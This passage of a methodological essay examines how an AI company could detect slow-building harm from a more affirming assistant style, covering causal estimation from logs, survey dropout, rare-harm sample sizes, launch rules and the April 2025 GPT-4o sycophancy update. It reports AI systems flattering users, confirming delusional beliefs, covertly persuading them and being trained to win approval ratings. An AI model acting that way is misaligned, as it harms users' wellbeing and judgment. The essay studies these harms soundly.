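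Lewis and Syrgkanis suggest that short blocks are enough if the company gives later outcomes less weight, since m then has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of observations. This doesn't help much with slow harm. If each day counts for 1% less than the day before, their rule requires blocks of about 700 days, and three years contain only one such block.

The single unit could also be a whole platform that changes its style for everyone on the same day. Averaging over many users removes most of the noise. If the daily average moves by only 0.05 points for unrelated reasons, seven-day blocks give a standard error of about 0.011, which is small enough to be useful. But every user gets the riskier style on half the days, and the platform has to stay the same for three years.

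### When the effect changes over time

A long series makes this stationarity assumption harder to believe. The company replaces its model, new kinds of users join, and the woman gets used to the assistant. Suppose an affirming day raises her score by 0.20 during the first six months of the data and lowers it by 0.10 during the following year. The average effect over the 18 months is zero, so the estimate would be around zero even though the assistant is now harming her. Using only recent data would avoid this, but it would further increase a standard error that is already too large.

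Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, show how much an analyst can learn about one unit without assuming stationarity or any model of the outcome. Their example comes from a hedge fund that randomly assigned trades to human traders or to an algorithm. The only randomness they use is in the assignment, so a company using their method must have randomised its actions and must know the probabilities.

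Their exact test starts by assuming that the style never affects the woman's scores, so she would have given the same scores under any sequence of coin tosses. The analyst can draw thousands of new sequences, compute the difference in her scores between "affirming" and "neutral" days for each, and count how often it is at least as large as the real difference. The resulting p-value is valid for a series of any length, even if her mood follows a trend or depends on the season.

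Bojinov and Shephard also estimate the average effect of an action on the outcome p steps later. With daily coin tosses the estimator can use nearly every score, so if her scores are centred on zero and have a variance of 1, three years of data give a standard error of about 0.06, which is much more precise than Algorithm 2. But the estimate describes only the effect of single affirming days within the history she actually had. Bojinov and Shephard accept this dependence on the observed history because one person can follow only one path. Comparing six months of constant affirmation with six months of neutral replies would require data from paths she never took, or an assumption about how the effects add up.

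### When the system learns from its users

A logging policy can also change because the system learns. If it learns only from the user it is talking to, the analysis can include that user's history in the user state, and different users remain independent. If it learns from everyone, its replies to later users depend on how earlier users responded, so the usual confidence intervals, which assume independent users, may be invalid.

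This can cause bias even when affirming replies have no effect. Suppose each one is followed by a score of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The system tries one affirming reply, then stops using the style if the score is −1 and tries once more if it is +1. The recorded average is −1 half the time and otherwise +0.5 on average, so its mean over many repetitions is −0.25. The mean is below zero because the system collects a second score, which could offset the first, only when the first is +1.

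Neyman orthogonality doesn't remove this problem. *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data* (Lin, Khamaru and Wainwright, 2025) applies a standard orthogonal estimator to 950 simulated observations from a learning algorithm, with 1,000 background variables. The estimates were biased downwards, and the confidence intervals contained the true effect less often than they should have. The paper corrects this by weighting each observation according to the known probabilities of the actions. Its model has one action and one immediate outcome per observation, so it doesn't cover delayed harm.

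*Post Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Syrgkanis and Zhan, 2023) extends the approach to sequences of actions, using the same backward estimation and linear blip functions as dynamic DML. As a system learns, it usually randomises less, so later users provide noisier information about the actions it has stopped taking. To keep the noise stable, the method weights each user's data at each step roughly by one over the square root of the action's variance. The company must have recorded the action probabilities when the system acted, because the system may have used each version of its policy only once, and nobody can reliably reconstruct the probabilities afterwards.

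The system also has to keep exploring. For confidence intervals to be valid in Syrgkanis and Zhan's main application, the variance of the logged action must shrink more slowly than t^(−1/L), where t is the number of actions so far and L is the number of steps per user. Over a million actions, the variance could fall to about 0.1% of its starting value with two steps, but only to about 59% with 26 steps, which is six months of weekly replies. A company studying a period that long should therefore keep the amount of randomisation roughly constant. Syrgkanis and Zhan show that the estimate's error then shrinks at the parametric rate even without weights, although this result does not cover the confidence interval.

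The method was tested on two-step simulations with 5,000 users, in which the share of random choices fell from 50% to about 7%. Unweighted intervals contained the true values too often or too rarely, and some became wider as more users joined. With weights estimated from the data, the intervals contained the true values close to the intended 95% of the time.

The theory also assumes that the unexplained variation in the outcome is the same whichever action the user receives. This assumption could fail in the case the company cares about most, where affirming replies harm a few vulnerable users and slightly help the rest. If the chosen features don't identify the vulnerable users, wellbeing will vary more after affirming replies than after neutral ones.

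### Borrowing from other users

Health researchers have a similar problem with phone apps that send people prompts several times a day. HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, randomized five times a day whether to send an activity suggestion. Its first study lasted 42 days, or 210 decisions per person. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (Liao, Klasnja and Murphy, 2019) uses such data to estimate what the average outcome would be if the app followed a different rule for a long time, such as a year.

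They solve for two unknowns together, the long-run average η and a function Q that measures how much better or worse than average a user will do from her present situation:

E[ outcome + Q(next state, next action) ] = η + Q(state, action).

The next action follows the candidate policy. An analyst can check this equation at every step in the logs, so the method does not need to multiply weights over a year. In a simplified case, the variance is proportional to the average squared state density ratio divided by the total number of steps. With 100 people, 210 steps each and the average squared ratio of 2.3 from the earlier example, the data would be as informative as about 9,100 steps recorded under the candidate policy.

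This efficiency depends on the Markov property and on stationarity. Liao and colleagues warn that stationarity will probably fail if the data leave out information such as a user's engagement or how burdensome she finds the prompts, and they advise collecting it through sensors or questions. They also assume that the long-run average is the same whatever state a user starts in. That assumption is reasonable when reliance fades, but not when a user has permanently lost touch with her sister. An extension lets the average depend on fixed traits, such as sex or genetics, but it doesn't cover a friendship that the assistant has damaged, because that isn't a fixed trait.

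*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (Hu and Wager, 2021) allows part of the state to be hidden. Its example is a health app that doesn't record mood, although mood persists and changes how people respond to prompts. The app must still choose its prompts at random, with known probabilities that depend only on what it records. The estimator weights each outcome by the ratio of action probabilities under the new policy to those under the logging policy, using only the last few steps. This works if the influence of old states fades, and the *mixing time* measures how fast it does.

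The analyst has to choose how many weeks of history to weight. In the earlier example of raising the probability of an affirming week from 0.5 to 0.9, each extra week multiplies the average squared weight by 1.64, so it is about 140 for the last ten weeks and about 20,000 for all 20. If 80% of a hidden influence carries over each week, about 11% of it remains after ten weeks, and the estimate misses that part. Halving the missed part takes about three more weeks of history, which makes the variance 4.6 times as large. Halving the random error too therefore takes about 19 times as much data (4.6 times four). At the parametric rate, it would take four times as much.

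Hu and Wager prove that, under their assumptions about overlap and mixing, no method can achieve a better rate in general. If the app recorded the full state, and users spent time in similar states under both policies, the error could instead shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the product of users and steps. Hu and Wager also point out that following the same people for longer can't remove the uncertainty that comes from which users the company happened to sample. If people respond differently, an estimate for the whole population will still have an error proportional to one over the square root of the number of users, however long they are followed.

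Pooling users therefore estimates the average effect across users, which doesn't settle the question about the woman and her sister. If 1,000 people each had three years of daily scores, and each person's estimate had the standard error of 0.23 from the seven-day blocks, the average effect would have a standard error of about 0.007. To estimate the effect on her, an analyst would combine her own estimate with that average. If true effects vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best combination gives her own estimate only about 16% of the weight, and her data reduce the uncertainty about her effect from 0.1 to about 0.09.

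The company could still learn how much people differ. If the effect were the same for everyone, the individual estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.227 from noise alone. If the true effects varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, that figure would rise to 0.248, and 10,000 users would be enough to tell the two cases apart easily. The company would then know that the style affects some people much worse than others, but not which ones.

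## Whether the outcome data contain the harm

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the company has a wellbeing score for every user and that the score reflects the harm. Both assumptions can fail. If the affirming style damages only the woman's friendships, for example, a questionnaire about her mood may show no harm. The company has several outcomes to choose from, and each leaves out some harms and some people:

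| Outcome | Harm it leaves out | People it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Harm that brings people back or doesn't change their use | Users who have left, apart from the fact that they left |
| Ratings of conversations | Harm the user hasn't noticed | Users who don't rate |
| Classifiers run on conversations | Harm the user doesn't mention | Users who have left or confide in someone else |
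| Wellbeing surveys | Anything the questions don't cover | Users who don't answer |
| Linked health records | Harm that doctors don't see or write down | Users without access to care, or who refuse consent |

### Engagement and ratings

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters, twice, about a year apart. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The study is observational, so isolated people may have turned to chatbots. But if chatbots do replace human contact, engagement will rise as the harm grows, as in the reliance example.

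A fall in engagement is also hard to interpret. A user who stops writing to an assistant may have resolved the quarrel with her sister that she was writing about, switched to a competitor or gone into hospital.

Ratings record what the user thought of the conversation, which can be very different from how it affected her life. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the affirming assistant consistently rated their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, but ended up less satisfied with their contact with other people.

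### What a conversation can show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used classifiers to look for *disempowerment potential* in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. The term means signs that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, replace her moral judgments with the assistant's, or lead her to act against her own values. Severe potential was rare, and the most common kind, for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential was much more common on some topics, and reached about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which would include the woman's quarrels.

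In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. The share fell below average only when users seemed to have adopted moral judgments or taken actions that went against their values, and these users often said they regretted it. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm mainly after the user has recognised it. The comparison doesn't prove that the potential caused the higher ratings, because people who want confirmation may rate more generously, and only some users rate at all.

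A conversation can have the potential to harm a user without actually harming them. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't detect harm that builds up over six months of conversations that each seem mild.

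A more accurate classifier would only partly solve this problem. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) points out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. In psychiatry, the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, while someone with disorganised thoughts may be no danger to anyone. The paper recommends also assessing the person after the conversation, for example by asking how certain she is of a belief, whether she would still consider evidence against it and how strongly she wants to continue, and then finding out how she slept that night.

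A classifier's score may also partly measure the assistant's action instead of its effect on the user. In the Claude conversations, the potential for false beliefs came most often from sycophantic validation, in which the assistant agrees with the user too readily. If the company used this classifier's score as the outcome, a more affirming style would raise the score almost by definition, even if it harmed nobody.

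The style can also change how much people tell the assistant. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that people felt more comfortable sharing personal information with a warmer model. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day trial with 992 people, also found that personalised models changed how participants shared information. Suppose 10% of users are distressed under either version of the assistant, and 30% of them mention it to the old version but 50% to the new one. A perfect classifier would find distress in 3% of users of the old version and 5% of users of the new one, although nobody is worse off. If a version were so cold that nobody mentioned their distress to it, the classifier would find none, and that version would look safest.

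### Survey questions and health records

A survey avoids these problems if the company asks about the outcome that the policy harms. Ibrahim and colleagues found that satisfaction with real-world social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 among users of the affirming assistant and 5.70 among users of the neutral one. They found no difference in how much time people spent with others or in their emotional wellbeing. A monthly question about mood, or one about how often people saw their friends, would have missed the effect.

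Health records can show more serious harm. According to PsyPost, researchers in Denmark searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have worsened the illness of 38 patients, most commonly through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. That is about 0.7 per 1,000 patients, but it doesn't estimate how often chatbots harm people, because staff record chatbot use only if they learn of it and think it matters, and nobody knows how the same patients would have fared without chatbots.

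The number of such notes rose over time. Søren Østergaard, a psychiatrist who worked on the study, told Healthcare in Europe that part of the rise probably reflects greater awareness among staff. A company that compared records from before and after a launch could mistake the extra notes for evidence of harm from the new version. Comparing users who received different styles in the same month would be better, since doctors are unlikely to know which style a patient received.

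Morrin and colleagues propose asking people to donate their transcripts and consent to having them linked to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. This would provide outcomes even for people who have stopped using the assistant or never answer surveys. But consent creates another selection problem. Sharma and colleagues found that in some conversations with severe potential, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that government agencies or their own families were watching them. People with such beliefs may be especially unlikely to let a company see their medical records.

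### People who don't answer

Randomising the replies doesn't solve the problem of missing questionnaire answers, because the replies can affect who answers. Suppose the new style lowers wellbeing by one point for 10% of users and doesn't affect the rest, so the true average loss is 0.10 points. If half of the unaffected users answer the questionnaire but only 10% of the harmed users do, harmed users will provide about 2% of the answers, and the loss will appear to be 0.02. If 90% of the harmed users answer it because they want to complain, the loss will appear to be 0.17.

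The company can correct for this if its log shows who is likely to answer. Let R be 1 for a user who answers and 0 for one who doesn't, π the probability that she answers given her recorded history, Y her wellbeing, and g the wellbeing predicted from that history. Average wellbeing is then

average of [ g + (R/π) × (Y − g) ].

This estimator is also doubly robust, so its bias depends on the product of the errors in π and g. The company can also use the quantity in brackets as each user's outcome in dynamic DML. In the example, suppose the harmed users all started writing late at night and nobody else did. Each answer from a harmed user would then have a weight of 10 and every other answer a weight of 2, and the estimated loss would return to 0.10. If nothing in the log distinguished the harmed users, every answer would have the same weight and the estimate would stay at 0.02.

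The correction therefore needs two conditions much like those for the actions. Among users with the same history, whether someone answers must be unrelated to how she feels, and every kind of user must have some chance of answering. The first condition is hard to believe if people stop answering because they feel bad and nothing in the log shows that they feel bad.

The company should keep surveying users who leave, because the effect of the new style includes what happens to people after it drives them away or after they decide they no longer need it. Giving more weight to the users who stay would instead estimate how people would fare if nobody left. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey no longer used the chatbots, so the researchers could not have learned how they were doing from the platform's logs.

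Only 37% of the original 1,182 participants in that study answered the second survey. Most of the others had stopped using Prolific, the site where the researchers had recruited them. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity of chatbot use lowered the odds of returning by about 37%, and the same increase in wellbeing lowered them by about 27%. A simple average of the answers would therefore underrepresent the people with the most exposure.

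Zhang and colleagues used a *Heckman correction*, which models the chance of answering alongside the outcome. Unlike weighting, it allows unrecorded traits to affect both, but it relies on assumptions about how these influences are distributed. It is most credible when the model includes a variable that affects whether people answer but not how they feel. Their model included the number of tasks each person had previously completed successfully on Prolific. A company could create a better variable by offering a randomly chosen half of its users more money to answer.

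Payment also reduces the problem directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid participants $10 to answer the final survey, and about 81% of each group did.

### Early and later results in trials of sustained use

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, with a browser extension blocking access. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, the fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the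 difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

Results from the first two weeks would therefore have correctly predicted the direction of the later effect on loneliness, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect grew. Participants who had given up AI for longer felt more competent and autonomous at the follow-up, but neither difference was significant at the end of the two weeks. Their emotional state didn't differ significantly at either time, so a company that measured only mood would have detected no effect.

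Missing answers could have affected these results. After two weeks, 85.9% of the fourteen-day group completed the survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. This may be because the fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI and the one-day group only $5.71. By a rough calculation, missing answers could account for an effect of 0.10 only if the extra people missing from the one-day group were about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, and an analysis that weighted for dropout gave similar results. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of those most attached to it.

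The trial tested giving up assistants altogether, so it provides little evidence about affirming replies in particular. Kirk and colleagues studied something closer to the company's question. They adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*, which included expressing emotions and showing personal interest in the user. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

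In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided building a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. People also became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, and mostly in the final week. First-day ratings would have overestimated the lasting appeal of these versions and would not have shown the growing attachment. After four weeks, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions also wanted more AI companionship in future. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no detectable effect on this desire a month later.

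The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), so a large average effect over four weeks is unlikely. These versions improved people's mood immediately after each conversation, and a company that used that improvement as a surrogate would have wrongly predicted a lasting benefit.

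In the trial, attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking version and weaker with the most extreme one, so the effect may also not be linear. An analyst who assumed a linear effect could underestimate the effect of a moderate increase in warmth.

Velez and colleagues tested whether the effects of repeated exposure add up. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations.

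Participants who used the covert version averaged just over two conversations in which it mentioned basic income. If the company had multiplied the effect of one open conversation by that number, it would have predicted a change of about 0.8, more than 20 times the actual change. The covert arguments were much shorter, and 40% of these participants never saw one. Logs have an advantage here because they record how often people receive the replies in ordinary use, whereas a laboratory test ensures that every participant receives them.

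None of the weekly one-question surveys found an effect during the eight weeks. They missed the small change that the final three-question survey detected, but they correctly suggested that any effect was small. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later, so the early result predicted the direction of the later one but overstated its size.

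The covert version also shows that users can become dissatisfied before their engagement falls. People who used it were more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it, but they didn't send significantly fewer messages. The payment they earned for holding at least ten conversations a week may have hidden a decline.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that talking to a companion chatbot every day for a week made people less lonely. The control group only reported its loneliness each day, so the trial doesn't show whether a chatbot is better than another person or another activity. Dropout was also higher with the chatbot (23% compared with 14%), although the paper reports that this didn't affect the fall in loneliness. The MIT and OpenAI trial found no significant effect on loneliness. A company therefore can't assume that a new style will do harm, or that a benefit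 seen in the first week will last.

### Harm to one user in a thousand

An average near zero doesn't rule out serious harm to a small number of people. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026) cites a figure from OpenAI that about 1.5 in every 1,000 ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts to it in a given week. Suppose a serious harm affects 1 user in 1,000 under the old version and 2 in 1,000 under the new one. If ten million people use the new version, 10,000 more of them will suffer the harm.

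To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise in an experiment, the company needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

users in each group, where p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.002. This gives about 23,500 per group, or 47,000 in total, and the company must know for every one of them whether the harm occurred. In a trial with 625 people, it would expect only about one case in both groups combined.

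The number rises quickly if the data are less complete or less accurate:

| How the company looks for the harm | Users needed |
|---|---|
| Experiment, outcome known for everyone | 47,000 |
| Experiment, classifier that finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users | 560,000 |
| Experiment, survey that a random 1 in 20 users answer | 940,000 |
| Logs, style chosen by coin toss each week for 26 weeks, outcome known for everyone | 1.2 million |
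| Experiment, average wellbeing only, each case scoring two standard deviations lower | 7.8 million |

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of users, false alarms would outnumber real cases by more than six to one, even under the new version. The calculation for the logs uses dynamic DML and assumes that the weekly effects add up over the 26 weeks. In the last row, one additional case per 1,000 users lowers average wellbeing by only 0.002 standard deviations. Averages detect this kind of harm poorly, so the company should count serious cases as well as averaging scores.

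The company can also study the users most likely to be harmed. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and disempowerment potential was more common when users were vulnerable. Suppose all the serious cases occur among a vulnerable 5% of users whom the company can identify in advance. Their risk would then rise from 20 to 40 per 1,000, and the company could detect that increase by studying about 2,300 of them. It would still have to screen about 46,000 users to find them, but it could afford to pay 2,300 people for interviews and ask for their consent to link their health records.

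## From an estimate to a warning

Suppose dynamic DML estimates that six months of the new style would lower wellbeing by 0.06 points. The company could stop the launch, run a small experiment or do nothing, and it should set a rule for choosing among these before it sees the estimate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that a responsible study should specify what would count as an adverse change, and why.

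A simple rule starts with a harm threshold h, the smallest average loss that would stop a launch. The company is worried only about harm, so it can use one-sided 95% limits, which lie 1.645 standard errors below and above the estimate.

- *Harm detected*: the upper limit is below zero.
- *Harm ruled out*: the lower limit is above −h.

Spotify uses both kinds of test, as Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. In one example, an experiment is meant to increase the minutes people spend on music. Spotify checks that podcast minutes haven't fallen by more than a set margin, and also tests both music and podcast minutes for any fall.

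The table applies the two tests with a threshold of 0.10 points:

| Estimate | Standard error | Lower and upper limits | Harm detected? | Harm of 0.10 or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.05, +0.01 | No | Yes |
| −0.02 | 0.44 | −0.74, +0.70 | No | No |
| −0.06 | 0.02 | −0.09, −0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.30 | 0.05 | −0.38, −0.22 | Yes | No |

The standard error of 0.44 comes from double reinforcement learning in the 20-week example. With so much noise, the company would detect no harm even if the new style were very bad for people. A company that launches whenever it detects no harm therefore has a perverse incentive to survey fewer users, because it will then pass more harmful candidates. If it launches only after ruling out harm, it has to collect enough data first. For a harmless style and 26 weekly coin tosses, it would need about 64,000 users to have an 80% chance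 of ruling out a loss of 0.10, according to the earlier sample-size formula.

If the estimate is −0.06 with a standard error of 0.02, the harm is probably real but smaller than the threshold, so the result passes one test and fails the other. The company has to decide in advance whether to accept such a harm. It also needs separate thresholds for groups it can identify. Otherwise it could correctly rule out an average loss of 0.10 while badly hurting a few vulnerable users.

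### How many warnings are right

Suppose 2% of candidates are harmful, the test detects 80% of those, and it wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 1,000 candidates, it would flag 16 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 16 of the 65 warnings would be right, or about one in four. In general, the share of false warnings is

απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π)),

where α is the false-alarm rate, 1 − β the power and π the share of harmless candidates. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, use this formula to correct the common belief that a significant result at the 5% level has only a 5% chance of being false. They apply it to a published test with 157 visitors, in which a new web page appeared to raise sales or sign-ups by 337%. The test had only about 3% power, so even if a third of such changes really worked, the result would have a 63% chance of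 being false.

The company could demand stronger evidence. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, about 65% of warnings would be right, but the same data would detect only 46% of harmful candidates. To keep detecting 80% of them, the company would need almost twice as many users.

I think a better response is to run a small, closely watched experiment after a warning instead of cancelling the launch. The company can then tolerate three false warnings for every correct one. Suppose the experiment also has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. About 84% of the candidates that fail both tests would then be harmful. But the two tests together would catch only 64% of harmful candidates, so the company shouldn't treat a good result in the experiment as proof of safety.

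These figures hold only if the estimates are unbiased. If confounding shifts every estimate by −0.05 and the standard error is 0.02, the test will flag about 80% of harmless candidates instead of 5%. Adding users would raise that share.

### Many outcomes and many launches

A company that tests ten outcomes for harm, each at the 5% level, has up to a 40% chance of a false alarm about a harmless candidate if the outcomes are independent. The usual correction is to test each outcome at 0.5%.

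Schultzberg and colleagues prove that a company trying to rule harm out needs no such correction if it launches only when every outcome passes. A candidate that does unacceptable harm to one outcome has at most a 5% chance of passing the test on that outcome, and so at most a 5% chance of launching. But a harmless candidate must also pass all ten tests. If each test has 80% power and the outcomes are independent, it does so only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 98% power on each outcome, which requires about 2.2 times as many users.

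The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on the number of launches. A platform that evaluated 10,000 changes a year at the rates above would get 650 warnings, 490 of them false. OpenAI reports making five major updates to GPT-4o focused on personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. At that pace, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about one false warning every four years. Conventional significance levels are too strict for launches that are this rare and reach hundreds of millions of people. A company in this position could raise the false-alarm rate to 20%, accept about one false warning a year, and detect 95% of harmful candidates with the same data.

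### How much hidden confounding it would take

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the conclusion. A common measure of that strength is Γ (gamma), the largest ratio that hidden factors could create between the odds of an action for two users with the same recorded history. A Γ of 1 means there is no hidden confounding, while a Γ of 2 means one user's odds of an affirming reply could be up to twice the other's.

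*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows how quickly a small hidden influence can add up. In a version of its example adapted to the company, half the users are going through a divorce that the log doesn't record. They get affirming replies in 55% of weeks and the others in 45%, so Γ is about 1.5. Everyone going through a divorce feels bad at the end and no one else does, whatever replies they get. Importance weighting would estimate that 55% of people feel bad after one affirming week and 45% after one neutral week. After 26 affirming weeks in a row the estimate would be 99.5%, and after 26 neutral weeks 0.5%, because an unbroken run of affirming weeks is about 200 times as likely for the people who end up feeling bad as for the others.

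Namkoong and colleagues conclude that this kind of evaluation is almost always unreliable when hidden factors can affect every decision. They therefore develop bounds for cases where only one decision, at a known time, is confounded. Their method finds the worst average outcome consistent with a given Γ by fitting a regression that weights errors on one side Γ times as much as errors on the other. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, it could distinguish a policy with early antibiotics from one without them up to a Γ of 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a simpler bound. But they found that overlap becomes a problem beyond about ten steps, and six months has 26 weekly steps. According to Rawat, bounds that allow confounding in every decision become uninformative at a Γ of about 1.5.

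Confounding in even one decision is a serious problem when effects on wellbeing are small. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the same kind of bound includes zero once Γ reaches about 3.4 for an estimated loss of 0.49, but only 1.13 for a loss of 0.05. A hidden factor that raised the chance of an affirming reply from 50% to 53% could therefore account for a loss of 0.05, which is the size of effect that platforms usually see.

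Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, bound a policy's long-run average outcome when hidden factors can influence every action. Their method requires that earlier actions not affect these factors, which might be true of a user's income. It isn't true of the woman's friendships if the assistant's replies have damaged them and her isolation now leads her to choose a more supportive setting. Kallus and Zhou warn that without this condition, the bounds might have to widen exponentially with the number of steps. Tan (2023), in *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, derives explicit bounds for hidden confounding in several periods, but even correct bounds can be too wide to use.

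The analyst usually has to guess a plausible Γ. A company that has kept the old model can instead estimate it by adding a piece of information to the model's input and seeing how much the replies change. In the earlier example, the assistant gave affirming replies to 70% of users who mentioned a separation and 40% of those who didn't. Γ is 3.5 if the analysis leaves out whether the user mentioned a separation, and 1 if the complete inputs are on record and the analyst adjusts for them.

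### Outcomes the replies can't have affected

The divorce example also suggests a direct test of an analysis. If the analysis finds that the replies affected an outcome they couldn't have affected, it must be wrong. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a *negative control*.

The company's questionnaire could ask users whether they separated from a partner before a certain date, and an analyst could then estimate the "effect" of later affirming replies on their answers. In the separation example, an analyst who adjusted only for the label "relationship trouble" would estimate that an affirming reply raises the chance of an earlier separation by 19 percentage points. After subtracting the old model's average reply to each input, the analyst should find no effect.

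The test can detect only confounders that are related to the chosen outcome. Asking about past separations won't reveal confounding by illness or unemployment, so the company should ask about several events. It also has to keep the answers out of the user state, because an analysis that adjusts for an answer will find no effect on that answer, even if the analysis is flawed in other ways.

### Backtests against past launches

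The company can also test its method on past launches by predicting each one's effect from earlier data alone, then comparing the predictions with long experiments or holdouts that measured wellbeing. But if 2% of launches are harmful, 50 past launches would contain only one harmful case on average. The company can get more harmful cases from helpful launches by swapping the old and new versions. If an update raised wellbeing by 0.10, replacing it with the older version would lower wellbeing by about 0.10. The company can take logs from the newer version, treat the older one as the candidate, and check whether the method predicts the loss.

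*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) reports a backtest of this general kind, though with a single action and a two-week period. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random group of devices, while other users could turn it on themselves. Young and Dillon tried to recover the experimental results using data from the users who had chosen for themselves. Careful methods succeeded for a general measure of device performance. Every method failed for the outcome the feature was designed to change, where the best estimate was a 54% fall, compared with a true fall of 43%.

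Sensitivity analysis would have pointed them to the wrong result. A confounder that explained only 1.3% of the remaining variation in both the feature's use and the outcome could have reduced the general estimate to zero, yet that estimate was correct. To do the same to the biased targeted estimate, a confounder would have had to explain about 75%. The analysis tested only whether an effect could be zero, not whether its size was right, and the targeted effect was far too large to be zero. Young and Dillon recommend testing other values besides zero, which for the company would include its harm threshold.

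The prediction models provided a better warning sign. For devices with the feature, the recorded variables predicted the targeted outcome barely better than guessing, which suggested that something important was missing. Some flexible models also gave estimates as biased as a raw comparison of the two groups when they were left at default settings instead of tuned.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update describes a launch decision made on conflicting evidence, with no rule for weighing it. Offline evaluations and A/B results were good, but some expert testers had doubts, which OpenAI decided weren't enough to hold back the update. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process.

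Two days after the rollout, early use and feedback showed that the model's behaviour was not acceptable. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night, before starting the full rollback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI had detected no harm but had not ruled it out. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. Ratings were an especially poor check because OpenAI had also added them as a reward in training, so it had trained the updated model to earn the approval that the test measured. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may together have weakened the main reward signal that had been restraining sycophancy. A company that evaluates each change separately could miss this kind of harm even with perfect estimates.

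We can only guess whether dynamic DML would have flagged the update, because OpenAI doesn't say what else it had logged. With the outcomes OpenAI names, I think the method would probably have shown the update as an improvement, because people liked the replies. A classifier for sycophantic replies would have caught the problem, but OpenAI could have run it on the new model's answers without estimating any long-term effect. The most promising outcome would have been a repeated survey about reliance on ChatGPT and satisfaction with other people, collected under earlier versions whose replies varied in how affirming they were. Even then, the update may have been more sycophantic than anything in the logs. OpenAI also withdrew it so soon that we couldn't have checked whether a warning was right.

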